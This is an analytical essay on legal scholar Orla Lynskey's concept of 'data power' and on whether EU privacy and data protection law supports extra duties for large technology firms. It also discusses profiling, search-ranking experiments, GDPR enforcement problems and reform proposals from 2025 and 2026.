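# Orla Lynskey on "data power" and the limits of privacy and data protection law

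## What is data power, and how is it exercised?

Data power is the legal scholar Orla Lynskey's term for the power that some technology companies hold because of the data they handle. These companies can profile individuals and influence what they think. Lynskey set out the idea in *Grappling with “Data Power”* (2019) and argued that European law already contains good reasons for placing extra duties on such firms. Her main examples were Google and Facebook.

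Lynskey came to the subject from competition law, the rules against abuse of monopoly and mergers that harm competition. Before becoming an academic, she worked in the European Commission's competition department and as a competition lawyer. According to the College of Europe's *Orla Lynskey* page, she practised in Brussels from 2007 to 2009, taught at the London School of Economics from 2012 to 2024, and is now Chair of Law and Technology at University College London.

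Lynskey also draws on data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the "processing" of "personal data" and defines both terms broadly. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, such as a customer's address or the list of web pages she visited. Processing means doing anything with such data, including storing them. Most of the duties fall on the data controller, the person or body that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use the data. If a shop pays an outside company to store its customer records, the shop is the controller and the storage company is a "processor", acting on the shop's instructions. A controller can be a ministry, a multinational or one person with a website.

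The GDPR rests on two rights that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists separately. Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. The two rights overlap a good deal, but one can apply without the other. An intruder who looks round a flat and writes nothing down invades privacy without processing any data. A payroll file may contain nothing intimate, but the staff still have a right to see what it holds about them and to correct mistakes. The European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty with its own court, includes a right to respect for private life but no separate right to data protection. Its court has read some protection for personal data into the right to private life.

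### From platform power to data power

In 2015 the European Commission opened a consultation on whether online platforms needed new rules, and "platform power" became the usual phrase for the problem. Lynskey (2017) criticized both words in *Regulating ‘Platform Power’*.

The term "platform" was too broad. The Commission defined a platform as a business that uses the internet to bring together two or more groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and creates value for at least one of them. Lynskey pointed out that Netflix fell outside this definition while it was funded entirely by subscribers, but would fall within it if it funded its films with advertising, because advertisers would be a second group of users. She doubted that a change in how a company earns its money should decide whether it faces regulation. Netflix did introduce a tier with advertisements in 2022, with no obvious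 immediate change in its hold over viewers. A looser definition, from a study for the European Parliament, covered Netflix and Spotify as they stood, but made it hard to distinguish them from a newspaper or a subscription television channel, except that they were digital.

Regulators interpreted "power" too narrowly. They took it to mean market power, an economic concept, so they left out the other kinds of power these companies had over people.

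In 2017 Lynskey proposed the term "digital gatekeeper" instead. She took the idea from Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar who had argued that companies controlling the flow of information online should bear more responsibility where that control affects democratic life. Lynskey widened it to include harm to a person's autonomy or dignity, even where democracy is unaffected, and control over access to people as well as to information. One of her examples was Drone+, an app that alerted users to press reports of military drone strikes. Apple twice refused to put it in the App Store, first as "not useful" and then as "objectionable and crude". The reports remained available elsewhere, but iPhone owners who had never heard of the app could not know it was missing.

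Two years later Lynskey dropped the label "gatekeeper" as well. She now wrote that "gatekeeper", "platform power" and "digital dominance" are all too broad, because they refer to an infrastructure or a characteristic without specifying the problem. This was a change of mind, since in 2017 she had recommended "gatekeeper" for describing what a company does rather than what it is. "Data power" at least names the supposed source of the problem.

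Lynskey's 2019 definition has two steps. She first describes a "multifaceted" power that digital platforms can draw on because they control where data go. All platforms can gather and control data to some degree, so she then limits data power to those with a superior ability to do so because of the volume and variety of data they can access. Variety matters because a search history, a week of locations and a list of friends together support guesses that none of them would support alone. Lynskey points out that in 2016 Google owned five of the ten most used smartphone apps in the United States and Facebook owned another three, so each could watch the same people in several settings. Takeovers helped bring this about, and network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join it, may have helped too.

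She rightly calls the notion "admittedly underdeveloped". She doesn't specify how much data, or how many kinds, would be enough to give a company data power. Her definition also brings back the word "platforms", which she had rejected two years earlier as too vague to regulate. And it is not obvious that everything she goes on to describe comes from data, which is even less clear for influence over opinion.

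### How data power differs from market power

In EU competition law, a company has market power if it can behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. To test for this, an authority first defines the market. It imagines a small but significant rise in the price of a product and asks whether customers would switch to something else. If they would switch from A to B, A and B are in the same market and each constrains the other. The authority then looks at factors such as market shares and how easily newcomers could enter.

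The test works well enough for products with a visible price, such as fruit or laptops. It is poorly suited to a service that is free to the user, because raising a price of zero by five per cent leaves it at zero and gives nobody a reason to switch.

One of Lynskey's two objections to starting from market power is that the resulting analysis can be far from what users experience. Her example is a social network and an online shop that both sell advertising. If the network raises its advertising rates, a maker of running shoes can move its budget to the shop, where people are already looking for shoes, so the two compete and the network is under pressure. But the shop is no use to someone who wants to keep in touch with her cousins. If her family are all on one network, she has no alternative to it, however strong the competition for advertisers. Lynskey says authorities prefer to examine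 the side of the market where money changes hands, so they are likely to see the competition and overlook the user's lack of choice.

I would be too quick to conclude from this alone that the law needs a new concept.

An authority could define a separate market for the users of social networks and ask who has power in it. Lynskey took some hope from the German competition authority, which was then pursuing Facebook on roughly that basis, but she doubted that such cases would succeed. In a case about Microsoft's purchase of Skype, the EU's General Court had held that high market shares in a fast-moving sector do not necessarily indicate market power. So this objection is partly about the habits of authorities and courts, which can change.

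Her other, more fundamental objection is that competition law is there to prevent economic harm. EU authorities ask whether consumers get lower prices, better quality, more choice and more innovation, and they count a loss of privacy only as a loss of quality. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn, for example, the Commission feared that the deal would push aside rivals with more privacy-friendly policies, and it obtained commitments from the companies. But Lynskey knew of no authority that had weighed worse data protection against a lower price, and she saw no sign that privacy's status as a fundamental right would give it extra weight. She had made the point more bluntly in her 2017 paper, arguing that on a purely economic view, an app that blocks trackers is worth no more than an app with transport information.

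Competition lawyers can answer that protecting fundamental rights is not their job. Lynskey agrees, but argues that nobody can then cite competition law as the reason no other regulation is necessary. She would still take market power into account. Experts who assess whether a country's media are diverse enough consider it alongside social and political indicators, and she suggests a similar approach for data.

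### The power to profile

Profiling is the use of personal data to infer someone's traits, interests or likely behaviour. A company records what a person browses and buys, often using cookies (small files that websites store on a visitor's device), sorts the person into categories, and decides what to offer. It can do this without knowing the person's name. In one of Lynskey's examples from 2017, a credit card company knows only that a customer is in the category of people in marriage counselling. That may be enough for the company to expect a default and quote a higher price for insurance. Lynskey thought that such nameless profiles might escape data protection law altogether. The GDPR's definition of personal data expressly mentions online identifiers, which makes this less likely.

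A seller with a good profile of a customer can estimate the most that customer would pay, and charge it. Some economists defend this practice on the grounds that charging richer people more lets the seller offer poorer people a price they can afford. Lynskey describes this defence but is largely unconvinced, because the seller has learned the customer's limit while the customer knows nothing comparable about the seller.

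Differences in quality are harder to spot. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2015 that consumer data might let firms work out the lowest quality a group of customers would accept without a matching price cut. A company that runs a marketplace or a search page could help firms do this by hiding some products from some people, or by listing lower-quality products first.

Data power can also be used to exploit people's weaknesses. American data brokers, which trade in personal data, have put people in categories such as "financially challenged". Someone with that label may start to see offers for payday loans, and someone labelled a risk taker may see offers for gambling.

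Most of this evidence concerns what firms *could* do. The 2019 article relies on studies by the UK's Office of Fair Trading to support the claim that profiling exploits vulnerability, but the finding Lynskey reports from them is that misleading price displays can make people overspend. A shop can mislead customers this way without knowing anything about them. Lynskey accepts that companies without data power also build profiles, but she argues that profiling does more damage when done by a company with data power, which already has what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls a "self-reinforcing data advantage" over its rivals and knows far more about its users than they know about it. That is plausible, but she offers no measurement of the difference.

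### The power to influence opinion

Lynskey is also concerned that these companies will "go beyond registering perceptions and create them". Her main evidence is computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's study of advertisements. Sweeney had found that a search for her own name produced an ad hinting at an arrest record, although the company behind the ad had no such record for her.

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names earlier research had linked mainly with black babies (DeShawn, Latoya) or white babies (Geoffrey, Jill). In September and October 2012 she searched for each name on google.com and on the news site reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads, clearing the browser's cache and cookies each time. Only one advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, used the word "arrest". The table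 shows the share of its ads that suggested an arrest.

| Site | Black-identifying first names | White-identifying first names |
|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | 291 of 488 ads (60%) | 308 of 638 ads (48%) |
| google.com | 335 of 366 ads (92%) | 53 of 66 ads (80%) |

Both gaps are statistically significant. Lynskey describes the result as a 25% difference on Google Search, but 25% is the difference on Reuters, where 60 is a quarter more than 48. The equivalent figure on google.com is 15%. The number of ads that appeared on google.com differed more strikingly, with 366 for 835 black-identifying names and 66 for 1,349 white-identifying ones.

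Sweeney's results don't establish whose power produced the pattern, Google's or the advertiser's. An advertiser gives Google the search terms, several versions of the ad and a bid, and Google decides what to show. Instant Checkmate maintained that it had supplied the same texts for groups of *last* names, without regard to first names. If so, the difference arose in Google's system, perhaps because the system favoured whichever wording had drawn more clicks. That would be power drawn from data, but from the pooled clicks of strangers rather than a profile of the person searching, since Sweeney had wiped the cookies. If Instant Checkmate's account is wrong, its own choices could explain the pattern. The results do show that an advertising system can attach a stigma to black people's names on a large scale, which is the harm that worries Lynskey, but they don't establish what role Google's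 store of personal data played.

Experiments on the order of search results raise the same question more sharply. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, three took place in a San Diego laboratory, one online across the United States and one in India. The American participants used a mock search engine called "Kadoodle" to choose between candidates from Australia's 2010 election. According to Smithsonian Magazine, everyone who searched got the same 30 pages, but for some groups one candidate dominated the top results. The Indian experiment involved 2,150 people during the country's 2014 election.

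Biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. In later work on a related effect, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), Epstein's group measures the shift as the percentage increase in the number of people voting for the favoured candidate. On that measure, a 20% shift in an evenly split group of 100 means 60 votes, not 70. Communications of the ACM reported that between none and 25% of participants noticed the bias, depending on the design. In the national American experiment, the 8.6% who noticed it moved, on average, even further towards the favoured candidate, according to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a replication by Epstein's group.

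None of this required personal data. The experimenters changed the order of a list, which would have worked on people they knew nothing about. Lynskey cites the experiments under a different heading, "media power", by which she means control over what users see and when. Data would matter in deciding whom to target. The Indian participants who knew least about the candidates were the easiest to sway, and a company would need to know something about its users to find such people. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* (2023), also from Epstein's group, studies messages sent only to a strategically chosen subset of users and reports a large effect. Such targeting is closer to data power than anything in the ranking experiments.

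Lynskey's last example is autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a search. In February 2016 the *New Statesman* reported that Google offered no suggestions after "Conservatives are", though it offered several after similar phrases about rival parties. Since suggestions draw on what other people have searched for, data play a larger part here than in Epstein and Robertson's fixed lists. But the episode is an anecdote, and it doesn't show why the suggestions were missing or whether their absence changed anybody's opinion of the Conservatives.

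Lynskey considers the objection that ranking matters more than profiling, since a low position in search results can ruin a business or keep an argument from being seen. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had warned as early as 2000 that search engines systematically exclude some sites. Lynskey replies that attention to data power does not stop anyone from dealing with ranking, and that the Commission had recently penalised Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. She adds that the earlier warnings had led to no extra duties for search engines, while the problem had grown because more people use these services, fewer companies control them, and data now allow a degree of personalisation and manipulation that was impossible before.

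Personalisation justifies a separate concept of data power more than the other changes do. A search engine that showed everyone the same slanted results would have the power that Epstein and Robertson measured, but a journalist could detect the slant by running the same search. If the engine slanted the results only for users it classified as undecided based on its data, the journalist might find nothing wrong.

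## Do privacy and data protection law support extra duties for firms with data power?

Lynskey acknowledges that when she wrote, no European privacy or data protection rule placed extra duties on a company because it had data power. But she argues that courts and legislators had often treated the volume and variety of data, and the reach of whoever uses it, as relevant to how much harm the data can do or how much the law should demand. A legislator who wanted to demand more of Google or Facebook would therefore be extending principles that European law already accepts. She calls this a "normative nudge". It gives lawmakers a reason to create new duties but doesn't give anyone grounds to sue a company.

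### Collecting and combining information

The argument starts with two judgments from 2000 in which the European Court of Human Rights considered files that state authorities kept on individuals. In *Rotaru v. Romania*, the file covered a man's political activities as a student decades earlier. The Court held that systematically collecting and storing information can interfere with private life even if the information is public. In *Amann v. Switzerland*, the authorities had made out a card on a businessman after tapping a call from someone at the Soviet embassy who wanted to order a hair-removal device from him. The Court held that the interference didn't depend on whether the card had inconvenienced him or whether its contents were sensitive.

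Lynskey is most concerned about combining data, which neither judgment addresses. She notes that the Court had not yet had a case about merging, say, tax and welfare records. She thinks such a merger can also interfere with private life, because data from different places reveal more together than separately. For support she cites *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not of what they said. The Court of Justice found that such records, taken together, allow "very precise conclusions" about people's private lives and are likely to make them feel constantly watched.

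Lynskey adds that, because information is power, whoever combines the data also becomes more powerful, which worsens an existing imbalance.

All three cases concerned surveillance by the state or for its benefit. A state can justify an interference, so an interference is not necessarily a violation. The judgments establish that collecting and combining personal data requires a justification, but not that Google needs a better one than a small shop does.

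### From states to companies

Human rights treaties bind the states that sign them, not companies such as Facebook. Lynskey addresses this limit with the doctrine of positive obligations, under which a state must actively secure people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. In one case she cites, *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), Dutch law offered no way to prosecute a man accused of sexually assaulting a girl with a mental disability, because she could not make the required formal complaint and the courts would not accept her father's instead. The Court held that the Netherlands had failed to protect her private life, although the accused had no connection with the state. By the same reasoning, states must protect people's privacy from companies, including those with data power.

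Some critics object that applying human rights to private parties "trivialises, dilutes and distracts from" the idea of human rights. The legal scholar Eleni Frantziou describes the fear that fundamental rights would become ordinary claims between private parties and lose their special constitutional standing.

Lynskey makes two replies. First, the duty would reach companies indirectly. Parliament passes a law to protect privacy and the company obeys it, so nobody has to treat Facebook as a party to a human rights treaty. She concedes that this is partly a semantic point. Second, she argues that people codified human rights to restrain state power, so it is legitimate to restrain private power of similar size in a similar way. She quotes a French government advisory body, the Conseil national du numérique, on multinationals whose influence "equals or surpasses that of the State".

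The reply about indirect effect is enough to answer the objection. The comparison with states is less convincing, because a company cannot arrest anyone or levy taxes, and a person can at least try to do without it. The doctrine of indirect effect is also too general to single out data power. States have positive obligations to protect people from violent neighbours and intrusive employers too, and a state could argue that it had met its obligations on data by adopting the GDPR. Lynskey calls the indirect extension of human rights to private parties "now widely accepted" and says that she wants to go further, which requires evidence that scale matters in law.

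### The apparent indifference to size

Much of the evidence suggests that privacy and data protection law does not support extra duties for firms with data power. The GDPR, like the law before it, exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice could have used this exemption to excuse small users of data from the rules, but it has refused to do so.

Bodil Lindqvist made a website and put details of her church colleagues on it without asking them, and prosecutors in Sweden brought criminal charges against her. In 2003 the Court held that the household exemption did not cover her, because anything on the open internet is available to an indefinite number of people. František Ryneš fixed a camera outside his front door after attacks on his family. It filmed his garden path and part of a public footpath. He could not watch the pictures live, and he deleted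 them weekly unless he needed them to identify an attacker. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption did not cover him either, because filming a public space is not a *purely* personal activity.

Lynskey argues that these cases give a false impression, and her main evidence is *Google Spain*, also from 2014. A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The Court held that Google could have to remove such links even where the newspaper was entitled to keep the notices online. It reasoned that a search engine affects people's rights more than a single website does, because it gives anyone who types in a name a "structured overview" of that person, joining facts that would otherwise be hard or impossible to connect. It added that the interference was worse because the role of search engines in modern society made the results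 ubiquitous.

Lynskey concludes from this that the scale of Google's data and its ubiquity both mattered to the Court. She admits that the Court did not expressly single out Google's size, but finds it implicit. She notes that a damaging link does more harm on Google than on DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine, because more people will see it.

That is surely true, but the Court didn't draw the distinction. The passage on ubiquity refers to "the internet and search engines" in general, so it would also apply to DuckDuckGo. The part about the structured overview supports Lynskey much better, because there the Court treated combining scattered information as a harm separate from publication, as it had in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

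### How the GDPR moved from size to risk

The rest of the argument draws on the GDPR's drafting history. In its 2012 proposal, the European Commission wanted to ease the rules for small and medium-sized firms. If data processing was only a sideline, they would not have to document all of it. They would not need a data protection officer, the person who oversees an organisation's compliance, and a first, unintentional breach of the rules might go unpunished.

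Critics replied that a firm's size is a poor guide to how much data it holds. In Lynskey's example, a handful of programmers with a fitness-tracking app may hold huge quantities of sensitive information, while a textile manufacturer with thousands of workers may hold very little. The European Parliament instead proposed requiring a data protection officer at any organisation that processed data on more than 5,000 people in any twelve months. The final text sets no numerical threshold. It requires an officer where, among other cases, an organisation's core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people "on a large scale".

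Elsewhere the legislators mostly replaced size criteria with a risk-based approach. Controllers must take measures suited to the nature, scope, context and purposes of their processing, and to the likelihood and severity of harm to people's rights. Peter Hustinx, a former European Data Protection Supervisor, explained that obligations are more detailed where the risk is higher and lighter where it is lower. Even harmless processing is not exempt. So "no enterprise is too small" to come under the GDPR, in Lynskey's words, but the volume, variety and reach of an organisation's data can affect both what it must do and how seriously a court takes the harm.

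One test based on headcount did survive. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, has pointed out that organisations with fewer than 250 employees need not keep full records of their processing, except in certain cases. The EU has since been rewriting this exemption.

### A "special responsibility"

In the abstract, Lynskey takes the conclusion further by describing the nudge as a foundation for giving firms with data power a "special responsibility", like the one competition law gives to dominant firms.

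EU competition law allows a company to be dominant but gives it a special responsibility not to let its conduct damage the competition that remains. For example, a small brewer may pay a pub to sell only its beer. If a dominant brewer does the same nationwide, its rivals may have nowhere to sell, and an authority can treat the payments as an abuse. A similar rule for data might let a small shop match its customers' purchases with their browsing histories while forbidding Google to do the equivalent.

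That example is not Lynskey's, and she gives none. The phrase "special responsibility" appears in her abstract but not in the body of the article. She says in the abstract that the article will briefly outline what the responsibility might entail in practice, but she never specifies what a company would have to do, or stop doing, to fulfil it. In the final part, she instead discusses measures for public authorities, such as stronger data protection legislation and limits on data-driven mergers. These may be good ideas, but they differ from a standing duty on a firm's own conduct.

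### Does the conclusion follow?

If the GDPR already requires more where the risk is greater, and data power makes processing riskier, then the GDPR already requires more of Google, and it is unclear why a separate duty based on power is needed. Lynskey considers a version of this objection and answers that data protection law has so far failed to curb data power, partly because authorities have enforced it weakly. But weak enforcement is a reason to enforce the existing duty before adding a new one.

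There is a better answer, although Lynskey doesn't spell it out. Under the GDPR, risk depends mainly on what an organisation does with data. A company with a map service, a video site and an email service can assess each one separately and find each acceptable, even though its power to profile people comes from having all three. The GDPR does cover combining the data, since the company would have to assess that too. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and there may be little to assess until it combines the data. In competition law, a firm has a special responsibility because of its dominant position. A duty based on power could therefore apply before any data is combined, and to the company as a whole.

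This makes a duty based on power useful, but it doesn't show that existing law supports one. The risk-based approach helps Lynskey less than she suggests, because it is about dangerous activities rather than powerful actors. The principle of data minimisation would have supported her argument better. It requires organisations to hold no more personal data than their purposes need, so it limits what they can do as well as what they actually do. She mentions the law's preference for minimisation only in half a sentence of her conclusion.

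Lynskey's use of *Lindqvist* raises another problem. She cites the case to show that reach matters even where volume does not. But if reach means that an indefinite number of people can see the data, a parish website has as much of it as Google, so reach cannot be used to identify who has power. Lynskey can reply that *Lindqvist* is about whether the law applies at all, while *Google Spain* is about how serious the harm is once it does. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also means that *Lindqvist* adds almost nothing to the case for extra duties, and that the relevant reach would have to be a company's actual audience, which the Court measured in neither case.

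The remaining argument, about combining data, is strong because the Court of Justice accepted it in two quite different settings. But it concerns only how much someone knows about *each* person. A private detective can assemble a very full picture of one man without having data power in Lynskey's sense. To justify a special duty for companies with hundreds of millions of users, the argument also needs the claim that profiling a whole population does further harm, for instance to elections. Lynskey believes this, but her legal materials contain little about it.

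Lynskey does not give a figure for how much data is too much, which she calls potentially the most difficult question. She acknowledges that large collections of data bring benefits, such as more relevant search results, so a threshold would have to mark the point where the disadvantages outweigh them. She argues that setting one is possible and points to comparable assessments. The Commission supports a Media Pluralism Monitor, which uses political, cultural, geographical and other indicators to assess risks to the diversity of each country's media. Competition authorities already weigh things that have no common unit, such as less choice against more efficiency.

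The comparison shows that experts can systematically describe a many-sided kind of power. But the monitor covers countries, and a poor result imposes no duties. A company would need to know whether it had crossed the threshold for extra duties. Legislators often set such thresholds by choosing a round number and defending it as workable, and several people have recently tried something similar for the GDPR.

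### Proposals since 2025 to vary duties by size

The change closest to becoming law would exempt more organisations from record-keeping. In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the exemption's limit from 250 employees to 750. The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) raises it to 1,000. An organisation below the limit must still keep records of any activity likely to create a high risk, and of core activities such as large-scale monitoring. Parliament approved the package in November 2026, and only the Council's formal approval then remained, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026).

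Lynskey's fitness app would probably get no relief for its main business, because its large-scale use of health data would fall within the exceptions. Her textile manufacturer would get none either if it had more than 1,000 workers, however little data it held. The text therefore corrects only part of the mistake that critics found in the 2012 proposal. It adds no duties for the largest companies. In a later edition of *A view from Brussels*, her column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Isabelle Roccia expected the text to change "barely anything" even for the firms it is meant to help.

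A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR for firms of all sizes. Under the original proposal, the same dataset could count as personal data for one company and not for another, depending on whether each could identify the people in it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in its position paper *Beyond Simplification* that data could then fall outside the GDPR at the stage when combining them is most dangerous. That would have weakened the part of the law on which Lynskey's argument most depends. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

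Other proposals would add duties for the largest firms. In March 2025 Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament who helped to write the GDPR, suggested three tiers: fewer obligations for small organisations, the existing rules for a middle group and additional requirements for the largest players. Voss called the top tier "GDPR plus", and it would cover very large online platforms, online advertisers and data brokers, according to *GDPR reform*, a critical commentary on the plan. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems supported the aim of refocusing on large technology companies but thought the idea needed more work, Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Leading EU lawmaker calls to reform GDPR with tiered approach*.

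For the bottom tier, Euronews (2025) reported a €500,000 cap on fines. It gave the example of VoetbalTV, a Dutch video platform for amateur football that went bankrupt after a fine of €575,000, which is €75,000 above the cap. A court overturned the fine.

A tier for companies whose business is personal data is closer to Lynskey's thinking than one based on headcount, but it is not the same as data power. For example, a data broker with six employees and one kind of data would belong in the top tier because of its business model. In an earlier *A view from Brussels*, Roccia asked whether size, risk or some combination should be the criterion.

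The best fit is the European Law Institute's *Simpler, Fairer, More Effective* (2025), a set of draft amendments from an independent body of European lawyers. It would impose extra duties on a "large-scale controller" only if the company also does something on a list of high-risk activities, which includes most profiling. A large-scale controller is either a company that the EU has designated as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act or one that processes data on more than 100,000 people in the EU, a provisional figure. The count excludes employees and people whose data the company uses only to carry out a contract with them, to do what they have clearly asked or to meet a legal obligation. An electronics shop with 200,000 customers would therefore not be a large-scale controller if it used their data only for bills and guarantees, but would become one if it started sending them targeted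 advertising.

| High-risk activity of a large-scale controller | People affected in the EU | Main extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| Any on the list, if based on consent | No further minimum | Consent normally expires after a year unless renewed |
| Trading personal data | 1 million or more | Entry in a public register |
| Any on the list | 10 million or more | Independent audit at least once a year |

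The institute singles out large controllers because they affect more people and have more opportunities to combine different sets of data, which is almost the same reason Lynskey gives. Its draft supplies the threshold and concrete duties that her article lacks. But apart from the gatekeeper route, the threshold depends on the number of people, not the variety of data, so the electronics shop with a mailing list falls into the same class as Google until the audits begin at 10 million. The duties in the first row mostly help individuals manage their own consent, and Lynskey has limited faith in that form of protection.

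## Why has data protection law not curbed data power, and what else could?

When Lynskey wrote in 2019, Europe had had data protection law for more than two decades. She argues that it had not curbed data power because it leaves much of the work to individuals and because authorities had seldom enforced it.

### The limits of individual control

The GDPR lets a person ask a company for a copy of her data, have it deleted in some circumstances, or move it to a competitor. Lynskey calls these "micro-rights". They may work well enough against a gym that keeps emailing a former member. To use them against a company with data power, a person would have to find out what data it has collected, whom it has shared the data with and what it has inferred, and then do the same for every other company in the chain. Even if she succeeded, the company would lose only one profile out of hundreds of millions.

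Lynskey cites a 2015 EU survey in which only 15% of people felt in complete control of the information they gave online. Two-thirds of the rest were concerned about this lack of control. The survey suggests that two decades of individual rights had not made people feel secure, although complete control is a high bar and people's feelings don't measure how much power companies have. Lynskey (2022) put the point more strongly in *Towards a holistic approach to effective data protection*, writing that key decisions about personal data cannot be left to individuals and that competition law should help.

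### How cross-border enforcement goes wrong

The GDPR was supposed to fix the enforcement problem by allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Four years after it took effect, Gentile and Lynskey's *Deficient by Design?* (2022) examined cross-border cases, which include most of those against large platforms.

In such cases a company deals mainly with its lead authority, which is the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. For many American technology companies that country is Ireland. If a Swedish user complains in Sweden, the Swedish authority informs the Irish one, which can take over the case, investigate and circulate a draft decision. Other authorities can object, but they must show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights or to the free flow of data. If the lead authority rejects a valid objection, the EDPB settles the dispute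 by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority issues a final decision on that basis.

Gentile and Lynskey argue that the lead authority has far more influence than the others, though all are meant to be equals, because it decides what to investigate and sets the fine. The Irish authority confined its inquiry into Twitter to the rules on reporting data breaches. Several other authorities thought Twitter had also broken rules on security and accountability, but the EDPB couldn't establish this because nobody had gathered the evidence. A German authority suggested a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, and the Irish authority set it at €450,000. The EDPB was firmer in its next case, against WhatsApp, where the fine rose fourfold after it intervened.

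The person who complained has even less influence. She has no guaranteed right to take part once the lead authority is in charge, and she may have to challenge its decision in the courts of that authority's country.

Gentile and Lynskey argue that the system would cause problems whoever was in charge. They don't excuse the Irish authority, which critics often blame for these problems. An Irish parliamentary committee reported that the authority had issued only four decisions in the 196 cases it was leading. Gentile and Lynskey also warn that authorities count cases differently, which makes national comparisons unreliable.

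They would prefer to get more out of the existing rules, with authorities cooperating better and the Commission taking governments to court if necessary. They are wary of handing cross-border complaints to the EDPB, because member states might resist, industry might find a single enforcer easier to capture, and complainants would lose a local point of contact. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, are more sympathetic to centralisation and distinguish regular cross-border cases from those "of common European concern". A case about data power would almost always be of common European concern.

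The EU has since chosen common procedural rules, which Gentile and Lynskey had regarded as a last resort. From April 2027, a regulation adopted in November 2025 will normally give authorities 12 to 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, with an extension for complex cases, and will give complainants a right to be heard. It should reduce delays and make the process fairer, but it keeps the lead authority system.

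### Can a law for everyone restrain the powerful?

Lynskey (2023) argues in *Complete and effective data protection* that the law's own breadth is another cause of weak protection. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "data controller" very broadly so that protection will be "effective and complete", but in Lynskey's view completeness can come at the expense of effectiveness.

One of her examples is a student society with a Facebook page. Under the Court's case law, the society is a joint controller with Facebook because the page helps Facebook collect data on visitors. But the society never sees most of those data and has no real control over them, despite its legal responsibility. If a visitor asks for a copy, the society has nothing to hand over and must rely on Facebook to respond.

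This breadth also creates work for the authorities, which must deal with police forces and doorbell cameras as well as Google. The Irish authority once had to reassure the General Post Office that public bins outside its premises would not break the GDPR. In a survey by the EDPB, 82% of the authorities said they lacked the resources to do their job. One study that Lynskey cites found that 85% of Europe's most visited websites kept tracking people who had opted out.

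Lynskey wanted more duties in 2019 and complained in 2023 that the law requires too much. These positions are compatible if the law requires less of a student society and more of Facebook. She suggests that legislators may need to reconsider whom the law covers and what each kind of controller must do. In her view, the real power lies with the companies that supply tracking tools rather than the millions of websites that install them.

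*Google Spain*, the judgment that did most to support Lynskey's 2019 argument, made Google's search engine a data controller. But the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data about matters such as health, religion and politics, which a search engine can hardly avoid. Read literally, the prohibition would have made Google Search illegal. In *GC and Others*, decided later in 2019, the Court held that it applied to Google only "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. Lynskey objects that the Court turned a prohibition into a right that individuals must exercise, and that companies could learn to design products that the law cannot cope with. The case also weakens her claim of a normative nudge, because the Court reduced the duty for the most powerful search engine in Europe.

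Lynskey's former co-author Gentile defends the law's breadth in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*. She argues that data protection applies widely because it is a fundamental right, and that its breadth makes it useful against powerful companies. She takes the criticisms seriously but connects many of them with a wider reaction against human rights. That connection may explain why some people welcome the criticisms, but it doesn't help the student society produce data it has never had.

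### A rival diagnosis

Lynskey thinks individuals are too weak to use their rights against powerful companies. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that individual rights would leave much of the problem unaddressed even if everyone could use them perfectly.

Viljoen argues in *Democratic Data* (2021 draft of an article for the *Yale Law Journal*) that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about populations. They can apply what they learn to anyone who shares the relevant features. Suppose 10,000 drivers let an insurer track their phones, and the insurer discovers that people who shop late at night have more accidents. It can charge every late-night shopper more, including those who refused the tracking. A driver who refused has no data to delete, and the volunteers may have no complaint. Viljoen objects that such uses of data can create or deepen inequality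 between groups, whether or not they violate anyone's dignity.

Viljoen therefore wants public, democratic institutions that represent everyone affected to decide what data to collect and for what purposes. Her argument includes an account of the harm done by profiling whole populations, which Lynskey's legal argument lacks. If the clicks of strangers determined which advertisements appeared in Sweeney's study, it also fits those findings better than the idea of a personal profile does.

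The two diagnoses lead to different policies. If Google were split into five companies, each would have less data power in Lynskey's sense, but all five could still draw the kind of inference that worries Viljoen. A very large public database, which looks dangerous on Lynskey's account, might be acceptable to Viljoen if it served a democratically chosen purpose. Viljoen's proposal has a weakness, since a majority can vote to exploit a minority's data. Individual rights exist partly to prevent that, so it would be unwise to replace them with voting.

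### Stronger data protection law

The most obvious of the three remedies in Lynskey's 2019 article is to make data protection law work better. She had the most hope for collective complaints. The GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to complain on their behalf. It also lets member states allow organisations to act without anyone's authorisation, but most states had declined to do so at the time. Since June 2023, a separate directive has required every member state to let approved organisations bring collective actions for consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR.

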